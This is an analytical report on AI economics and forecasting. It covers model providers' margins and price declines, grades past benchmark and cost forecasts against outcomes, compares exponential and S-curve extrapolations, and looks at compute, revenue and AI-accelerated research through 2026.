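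Published figures conflict on whether OpenAI's gross margin rose or fell in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the adjusted gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 because inference costs quadrupled and the company had to buy expensive capacity quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* puts the margin at 39% in the first quarter of 2026. But the accounts described in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* show a cost of revenue of $2.65 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, and $7.5 billion on $13.07 billion in 2025, so the margin rose from 28% to 43%. The two calculations may treat the cost of free users differently.

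OpenAI also expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Much of its spending goes to research and new data centres, so it may not be serving customers at a loss. Neither company has published its margin on any individual model, so it remains uncertain how much of the Luna cut came out of profit.

### What could last three years

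Anthropic's margin suggests how much further competition could lower prices. If the company sold at its serving cost, its prices would see a one-time 6.8-fold drop, but it could not do that for long because it would have nothing left for research. If serving costs took half of its revenue, prices would fall about 3.4-fold. Providers with thinner margins have less room to cut prices.

Hardware and methods can keep lowering costs after margins stop shrinking. If hardware kept improving 1.4-fold a year, and methods and data kept adding the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, the price of a given level of quality would fall about 74-fold over three years, or 4.2-fold a year. If competition also eliminated a margin as large as Anthropic's, the price would fall about 500-fold over the same period, or 8-fold a year.

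If the 13-fold yearly decline that Roodman measured continued, prices would fall about 2,200-fold in three years. Even if margins like Anthropic's disappeared, methods would have to improve almost fivefold a year to sustain that decline. That is possible, especially if AI speeds up the engineering, but it would be faster than the estimated trend.

The threefold gain may be hard to sustain because it includes savings that developers can make only once. Caching can save little more where hit rates are already near 100%, and precision can perhaps be halved once or twice more. If methods and data yielded only a twofold gain each year after these savings ran out, costs would fall about 2.8-fold a year.

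Chip rents could raise or lower serving costs in the short run. Anthropic expects to use more short-term capacity, which costs it significantly more than capacity under long contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). By early December, however, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. In the worked example, a fall in rent from $3 to $2 an hour would cut the cost of every token by a third.

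Smaller models are the most important source of savings that could continue, but they learn partly from larger ones, so if the best models stopped improving, the price of a given level of quality would probably fall more slowly.

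## How good were earlier forecasts of quality and cost?

Forecasters who looked one to three years ahead usually underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, sometimes by a wide margin. Two well-known forecasts that cost would fall tenfold each year were roughly right for buyers who switch to the cheapest adequate model. The best-known sceptics correctly described the trouble with pretraining, but some expected too little from other ways of improving models.

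### The surprise of June 2022

In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasts came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Two of the benchmarks, MATH (a set of competition problems) and MMLU, became standard tests for language models.

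The forecasters expected language models to score 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%. Both scores were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores above 50% until 2025.

The size of the MATH error depended on one release. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on June 30, the day the question closed. If Minerva had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high.

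Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution the forecasters could enter, which may have made them look more certain than they were. But Steinhardt had paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, and Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH record would exceed 50.3% by 2026.

Forecasts made just after Minerva were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, which he later scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better, but the MMLU result again fell far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave.

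The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, some of them experts on the subjects of the questions and others superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what then happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
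| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. So general pessimism about technology does not explain their low forecasts for AI.

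### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey of 421 people from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). It asked what the best scores would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers with the results:

| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
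|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good, given how far the scores moved. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and across the five benchmarks, about 81% of those ranges did. That is almost perfect calibration, but five results from a single year can't show that these forecasters are well calibrated in general.

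While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath record to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. The good overall median therefore combines earlier forecasts that were generally too low with later ones that were generally too high.

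The survey attracted people who expected fast progress. Half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the corrected figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

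Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a formula to make forecasts for almost the same date. They first compared six methods on past data from 38 models. Each method predicted a model's benchmark score from either its release date or the computation used to train it. Two methods predicted the score directly, and four first estimated a measure of general ability and then predicted the score from that.

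The method they chose had the second-smallest error. It uses Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers users prefer. With $t$ as the release date, the method fits

$$\text{Elo} = a + bt, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c + d\,\text{Elo})}}.$$

The first equation fits a straight line to the Elo ratings of record-setting models by release date. The second converts an Elo rating into a benchmark score along an S-curve. On past data, the method's typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points. Pimpale and colleagues preferred it to the most accurate method, which had an error of 8.2 points, because release dates and Elo ratings are public for almost every leading model.

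For January 2026 they predicted that agents with well-tuned supporting software would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench. Compared with the records at the end of 2025, the SWE-bench Verified forecast was 6 points too high and the Cybench forecast 16 points too low. These errors are about as large as the tests on past data would suggest. They also predicted 54% and 55%, respectively, for agents with only a simple setup. Those figures cannot be checked against the records because tuning makes so much difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple software and 62.2% with the best public version.

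Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, which was much too low. They expected models to match the human experts around December 2026, but models did so about a year earlier. That date was within their 95% interval, August 2025 to May 2033, but an interval of almost eight years is little help for planning. They had warned that progress might be faster than they predicted, because their data came mostly from models without long reasoning. The comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because the record covers only five of RE-Bench's seven tasks.

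*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems that take over AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%. The largest benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

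### Mathematics in 2026

Forecasts for the following year were less accurate than the 2025 survey. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and others for quantified predictions (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The writer Benjamin Todd joined it in August 2025 and predicted that the FrontierMath record would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The record was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

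Todd predicted that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. That forecast was again well above the average, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points. When ability grows steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

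FrontierMath shows how much the second mistake can matter. The record was 2% when the AI Digest survey opened and 40.7% thirteen months later. A straight line through those two points gives about 67% after another nine months. An S-curve through the same points gives about 89%, much closer to the actual 94%. The LEAP panel did not have the 40.7% figure in August 2025. The S-curve suggests that the jump in 2026 required only a modest acceleration, though a curve fitted to two points with hindsight is weak evidence.

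Later forecasts had a similar problem. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Eighteen days later, METR added a Claude Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most of the growth the panel had expected over eight months happened before the survey closed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its writer's mid-January forecast for the 50% horizon looked clearly too low by early March.

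### Tenfold a year

In November 2024, Appenzeller estimated that the price of the cheapest model matching GPT-3's MMLU score had fallen 1,000-fold in three years, from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.06, or tenfold a year. For a score near GPT-4's, the price had fallen 62-fold in about 20 months, or roughly 12-fold a year. He expected prices to keep falling but warned that the rate might slow, because it was unclear how much more some of the causes, such as lower numerical precision, could contribute.

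Altman similarly wrote in a February 2025 blog post, "Three Observations", that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.

Later measurements lie on both sides of that figure. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year up to November 2025, and Roodman found a 13-fold annual fall up to 2026. Both include prices from before the forecasts, so neither tests the forecasts on later prices alone, but they give no reason to reject tenfold as an average.

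The difference between these rates compounds. If prices fall tenfold a year, a given level of quality becomes 100 times cheaper in two years. At 5.3-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found on GPQA Diamond, it becomes only 28 times cheaper, and at 13-fold a year it becomes 169 times cheaper. A company that had budgeted on the tenfold rule could therefore have paid anywhere from about 40% less than it planned to 3.6 times as much.

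The tenfold forecast was far too optimistic for a company that keeps buying a typical model instead of the cheapest adequate one, as Zhu's much slower rate for the whole market shows.

Appenzeller's warning that price declines would slow was right for old levels of quality but not for new ones. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. GPT-3's score was already three years old when Appenzeller wrote, so its price has probably fallen more slowly since. The average rate of decline across all scores stayed high because models kept reaching new scores.

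Appenzeller also thought the leading companies were, for the time being, leaving the cheap end of the market to others. That had changed by July 2026, when OpenAI steeply cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna.

### What the sceptics predicted

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, estimated how much larger training budgets would improve a model's programming. He started from results that OpenAI had published with GPT-4, assumed that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, and extended the curve. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, gives these rates of success on a set of programming problems:

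| Cost of training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | just over 91% |

On this curve, each tenfold increase in spending removes roughly a quarter of the remaining failures. Nobody can check the last row, because no company has spent a trillion dollars on a model and developers have changed their methods as well as their budgets. Lohn did not predict that performance would stop there, and he pointed out that developers had already reached 94.4% on the full test by using GPT-4 more inventively. Matching that score through scaling alone, he estimated, would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. His conclusion that ingenuity could beat large-scale investment fits 2024 and 2025 well, when reinforcement learning and longer reasoning brought most of the progress.

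Lohn's evidence that the largest training runs were slowing down has held up only partly. He noted that the gap between GPT models had doubled each time, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. OpenAI's next much larger pretraining run produced GPT-4.5, which came out only about 700 days after GPT-4. But Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in February 2026, with very wide uncertainty, that no company had done a substantially larger run since GPT-4.5. Lohn also expected high running costs to push companies towards smaller models, and they did.

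The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in "AI scaling myths" (2024), an article in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that scaling might continue for a couple of orders of magnitude or might already be over. Almost any outcome fits that statement, but several of their other claims are specific enough to score.

They thought that building ever larger models would be a poor business decision, and that developers would train smaller ones for longer instead. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the expensive GPT-4.5 supports this view. They also said that researchers were turning from larger data sets to better ones, which is consistent with Patel and Han's experiments.

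Later evidence counts against other parts of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that language models could do little beyond the tasks represented in their training data, and cited poor results on tests of learning unfamiliar skills. By late 2026, the best models scored highly on two such tests, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that capability was no longer the main barrier to adoption. That is hard to reconcile with the rapid growth in demand for frontier models that OpenAI reported in 2026, although cost remained a barrier too.

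They also warned that you can't tell from a trend line when the trend is about to end, and events since 2024 have not weakened that point. Computer chip clock speeds, for example, rose for decades and stopped rising in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases were no longer worth the cost.

The writer Cal Newport made the most directly testable of the three sceptical arguments. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published two weeks after GPT-5's release in August 2025, he asked whether current AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". He argued that larger pretraining runs had brought diminishing returns after GPT-4, and that companies had turned to later stages of training. OpenAI's loss figures, published more than a year later, show that he was right about this.

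Newport concluded that such training could gradually improve products but could not deliver further large leaps. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored 150, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 ten months later. That is a gain of about 15 points a year, the same rate as the trend since 2024. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall again within about six months of Newport's article.

Customers' spending suggests that 2025 models were much more useful than those of 2024, although Gary Marcus, quoted by Newport, said he did not hear many companies describe them that way. By Epoch AI's figures, the leading AI companies' annualised revenue rose about 4.8-fold during 2025. Some of that growth came from new customers trying the products, but such a large rise would be strange if the products had barely become more useful.

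### Do the errors share a direction?

The table collects the main numerical forecasts. For Todd's, the deadline is still to come, but the record has already passed his figure.

| Forecast | Date made | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | August–September 2021 | MATH at 12.7% by June 2022 | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| Hypermind | August–September 2021 | MMLU at 57.1% by June 2022 | about 68% | 11 points too low |
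| Tournament experts | 2022 | 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 | gold standard reached | too low |
| AI Digest survey | winter 2024–25 | RE-Bench at 1.1 by end of 2025 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| AI Digest survey | winter 2024–25 | SWE-bench Verified at 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| AI Digest survey | winter 2024–25 | Cybench at 62% by end of 2025 | 82% | 20 points too low |
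| AI Digest survey | winter 2024–25 | OSWorld at 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| AI Digest survey | winter 2024–25 | FrontierMath at 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | SWE-bench Verified at 87% by January 2026 | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | Cybench at 66% by January 2026 | 82% | 16 points too low |
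| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | RE-Bench at 0.73 by January 2026 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |
| Todd | August 2025 | FrontierMath at 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | 62 points too low |
| Appenzeller | November 2024 | price falls tenfold a year | 5- to 13-fold a year | within a factor of two |
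| Altman | February 2025 | price falls tenfold a year | 5- to 13-fold a year | within a factor of two |

Most of the forecasts of quality were too low, and the three that were too high were all for SWE-bench Verified. Models had already solved 72% of its problems by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested could together solve only 87%. Forecasters expected models to solve the last problems sooner than they did.

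Some of this imbalance is built into the questions. A record score cannot fall, so a forecast for a hard new test has little room to be too high. When Hypermind's forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, the record was 6.9%, so their forecast could be at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. Probabilities give a fairer comparison, and they still show a bias in the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave the four AI results an average probability of only 9.7%. The AI Digest respondents, however, gave ranges of about the right width.

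The organisers of the Hypermind forecasts, the tournament and the survey fixed their questions in advance and published the misses along with the successes, so selection of famous forecasts cannot explain the results. But they chose which benchmarks to ask about, and researchers and companies work hardest on the tests that get the most attention. Steinhardt's contest also included a test of how well image-recognition systems resist deliberate attempts to fool them. Progress on it was slower than the forecasters expected, and far fewer people remember that result than the one on MATH.

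Public predictions chosen for their fame give the opposite impression. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it considers the loudest claims about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four had failed because they overestimated AI, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Three of the four were about AI's effects on work, which have generally come more slowly than high benchmark scores.

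Selective quotation can make past forecasts look either too optimistic or too pessimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven well-known mathematics problems, during 2025. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median estimate for AI solving a problem of that kind was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. If so, McLau's forecast was less than a year too early, and the survey's median estimate was almost 28 years too late.

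A complete record from a single forecaster avoids this kind of selection. The annual State of AI Report has graded all 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Year-ahead predictions about AI therefore often fail, but these totals don't show whether the wrong ones predicted too much or too little.

Some of the errors in the table also share a cause. A single advance can raise scores on many tests at once, so everyone who failed to expect it makes the same mistake. Minerva accounts for the largest miss of 2022. Reasoning models probably explain much of what forecasters missed on Cybench, OSWorld and RE-Bench in 2025, and rapid progress in mathematics explains the misses of 2026. Three surprises in the same direction are some evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate progress, but much weaker evidence than ten independent errors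 would be.

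## How far can the trends be extended over two to three years?

Extending a yearly rate over several years compounds any error in it. The table extends three yearly rates of decline in the price of a given quality. The first is about 3-fold, which falling costs alone might produce once the one-time savings run out. The second is 13-fold, Roodman's measured average. The third is 40-fold, the rate in Epoch AI's data for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond.

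| Yearly fall | After two years | After three years | Price of a $1,000 job after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 27-fold | $37 |
| 13-fold | 169-fold | about 2,200-fold | 46 cents |
| 40-fold | 1,600-fold | 64,000-fold | 1.6 cents |

The fastest yearly rate is about 13 times the slowest, so after three years the results differ by a factor of nearly 2,400. Smaller uncertainties also compound. The forecasts of a tenfold yearly fall were right to within a factor of two, which becomes a factor of eight over three years.

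How much the choice of rate matters depends on what the projection is for. A company with one fixed job saves at least 96% in every row, and the choice of rate changes its budget by less than $40. But the number of such jobs that $1,000 will buy could be 27 or 64,000, depending on the rate.

### Exponential or S-curve?

These sums assume that the rate lasts. Growth that eventually levels off often follows an S-curve, which begins almost exactly like an exponential. Let $K$ be the ceiling of the S-curve, $t_0$ its midpoint, and $\tau$ the time constant, the time in which the exponential grows 2.7-fold. Then

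$$E(t) = K e^{(t-t_0)/\tau}, \qquad S(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-(t-t_0)/\tau}}, \qquad \frac{E(t)}{S(t)} = 1 + e^{(t-t_0)/\tau}.$$

| Time | Exponential divided by S-curve | S-curve as a share of its ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 time constants before the midpoint | 1.05 | 5% |
| 1 time constant before | 1.37 | 27% |
| Midpoint | 2 | 50% |
| 1 time constant after | 3.7 | 73% |

METR's time horizon doubled about every 131 days after 2023. If it were following an S-curve at that rate, it would be only 5% below the exponential trend 19 months before the midpoint, and 50% below at the midpoint. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, so a single measurement could miss even a twofold shortfall. Several successive models below the exponential trend would reveal the slowdown somewhat sooner, but it would still be detected late, because the horizon can double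 only once more after the midpoint.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the 15 record-setting models in METR's data up to November 2025. The curve's midpoint, June 6, 2025, had already passed. They explained this with two overlapping waves of progress, in which the ability of base models levelled off and reasoning then multiplied it. When they fitted the waves separately, the midpoint fell in November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

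They also proved that a product of several S-curves, each rising as the one before it flattens, keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. On this view, exponential growth lasts only as long as researchers keep finding new techniques.

The simple S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 instead of 340. But the comparison is lopsided, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve to the horizon itself, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. With their method, a ten-minute error counts as much for GPT-5, whose horizon is hours, as for GPT-4, whose horizon is a few minutes, so the latest models largely determine the curve. Ge and colleagues said the data alone could not rule out either shape, and that continued exponential growth was plausible.

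Later models went well past the simple S-curve. The curve's midpoint is June 2025, and an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. METR's revised time horizons are 2.0 hours for o3, released shortly before that date, and 3.6 hours for GPT-5, released shortly after, so the ceiling should have been about 4 to 7 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours. The two-wave explanation is also harder to defend now, because OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall again in 2026.

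Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 reply, compares the S-curve forecast with years of official projections that solar power's growth was about to level off. It accepts that every exponential ends, citing the airspeed record. Propellers, turbojets and ramjets each raised the record, until nobody was willing to pay for something faster.

For a trend that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that it will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is $a$ years old, the chance that it ends within the next $s$ years is then

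$$1 - \frac{a}{a+s}.$$

Counted from 2019, the trend was seven years old, which gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years. This estimate depends heavily on the starting date. The faster trend of the reasoning models began in September 2024, and the same formula gives 48% for a trend that is 2.2 years old. A trend could also end because progress speeds up, not just because it plateaus.

Curve-fitting has not settled how far the trends can be extended. Epoch AI tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, by fitting each to early data and scoring its predictions of later data. None of the eight levels off, so the test could not have favoured a plateau. It mainly measured error over the next six months, and over a year at most, so a curve that did well may still fail over three years. Fithian points out that METR's method does not use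 release dates, so the exponential is only a pattern in the results, with no mechanism behind it.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from 2026, estimates that the time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because RL will by then take up a sizable share of computing budgets, which is much the same reason Ord gives. One more year at tenfold and two at threefold would multiply the horizon by 90, compared with 1,000 for three years at tenfold.

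### Why task scores are harder to predict than loss

Scaling laws predict loss well, but customers care about performance on tasks, which is harder to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced where the predictability disappears, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. It started from the log probability a model gives to the correct answer. To turn this into a score, a benchmark calculates the probability of each listed answer, divides each by their total, picks the most likely answer, and marks it right or wrong.

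The researchers measured how closely the result on each question tracked training computation at each stage. On a benchmark of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the start, but only about 40% did after the program compared the correct answer with the listed alternatives. Counting answers as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation again.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that is not among the options. It chooses correctly. A larger model gives the correct answer 4% and the wrong one 5%, so it gets the question wrong even though it is twice as good at predicting the correct text. To forecast the score, a researcher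 must also forecast how the probability of each wrong answer will change, which ordinary scaling laws do not cover.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted scores directly from training computation. Their formula is

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where $Q$ is the score after subtracting what guessing would earn, $C$ is the computation, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each benchmark. If ten times the computation halves the right-hand side, a score of 50% rises to 71%, then to 84% and then to 92%.

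They fitted the formula to smaller training runs and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times as large. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. This is good evidence that average scores are more predictable than researchers had thought. But the test held the training data and methods fixed. If spending grows 3.6-fold a year and hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, developers would reach runs 6.7 times as large in about 14 months, and they would change their data and methods in that time.

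In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested whether such curves still hold when methods change. They collected thousands of open models that developers had trained further after pretraining. For each of six benchmarks, they drew an S-curve of score against pretraining computation, placed so that 98% of models should fall below it. They checked each curve against models from the following three months. On four benchmarks, the share below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve.

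The curves were least stable in mathematics, which is also where RL works best and where methods were changing most. Over two to three years, the formulas are therefore more useful for predicting scores on knowledge tests than on reasoning tests, and they cannot predict scores on tests that do not yet exist. Pachocki concedes that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Free Press Journal reports that he also warned that OpenAI may not be testing for the next abilities to emerge.

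### Computation, power and money

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) concluded that a training run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with electric power and chip supply as the tightest limits. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. At the growth rates above, training runs that use $10^{26}$ operations today would grow to about $1.3 \times 10^{28}$ in three years, far below the size Epoch AI considered feasible. Runs ten times as large today would grow to about $1.3 \times 10^{29}$, just under that size.

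A company's total demand for power could become a problem sooner, because it also includes experiments and serving. OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled in 2025 to 1.9 gigawatts, according to ServerNews. If it kept tripling each year, it would reach 51 gigawatts by the end of 2028, about a tenth of the average electricity use of the United States. It is hard to imagine one company growing that much, so the tripling probably has to slow within the period.

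The cost grows just as quickly. If spending rises 3.6-fold a year, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run today will spend $47 billion on one in three years. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Revenue has therefore recently grown fast enough to pay for larger runs.

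But that figure could have risen without any company's growth speeding up. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. If two companies of equal size grow 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, their combined revenue rises 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, because the faster-growing one makes up more of the total by then. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep its pace at its new size. Anthropic's growth had slowed by the third quarter.

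Investors also put $81 billion into Anthropic in its stock market listing on November 19, the largest ever, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. The company's market value then fell from $2 trillion on the first day to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

*My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) uses the American space programme to show how this kind of growth can end. NASA's funding grew about 40-fold in its first seven years. Its share of the federal budget then halved within five years and never recovered, although there had been no sign of this decline in the technology itself.

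If spending on pretraining stopped growing, about two-thirds of the improvement expected over three years would still occur. Better hardware and methods would continue to multiply effective computation by 3.9 a year, or 60-fold over three years, compared with about 2,700-fold if spending kept rising. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues used, a 60-fold increase removes 47% of the loss above the floor, and a 2,700-fold increase removes 71%. The two-thirds estimate is probably too optimistic, because researchers need computation to find better methods, and a spending freeze would limit their experiments too.

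### AI doing AI research

AI itself could accelerate the trends. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain November 2026 estimate that AI use caused about 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace. By that estimate, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

Anthropic's staff believed AI helped them far more than that. The Indian Express reports that those using the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the informal polls as very weak evidence, and noted that speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

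METR also said its figure could be too high or too low. The speed-up may look larger than it is because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and the index covers tasks that are easy to check. But automating more of the research could increase the speed-up further. METR's finding of no major bottleneck covered only the next 12 months, and its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study. The assessment therefore supports a one-year projection much better than a three-year one. It surprised well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

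*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether the acceleration could sustain itself. With a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed supply of chips, progress can keep accelerating only if AI improves fast enough in capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all) and efficiency (how much research it does per unit of computation).

AI would have to both handle more tasks and become more efficient. If it did nine-tenths of a project instantly, people would still need a tenth of the original time for the rest. If it could do every task but became no more efficient, the fixed supply of chips would have to be spread over more tasks.

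Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research. A return of 1 means that doubling the total research done so far doubles the output that the improvement makes possible, which is just enough to support the next doubling. Acceleration sustains itself only if both returns exceed 1.

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

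Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of them. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

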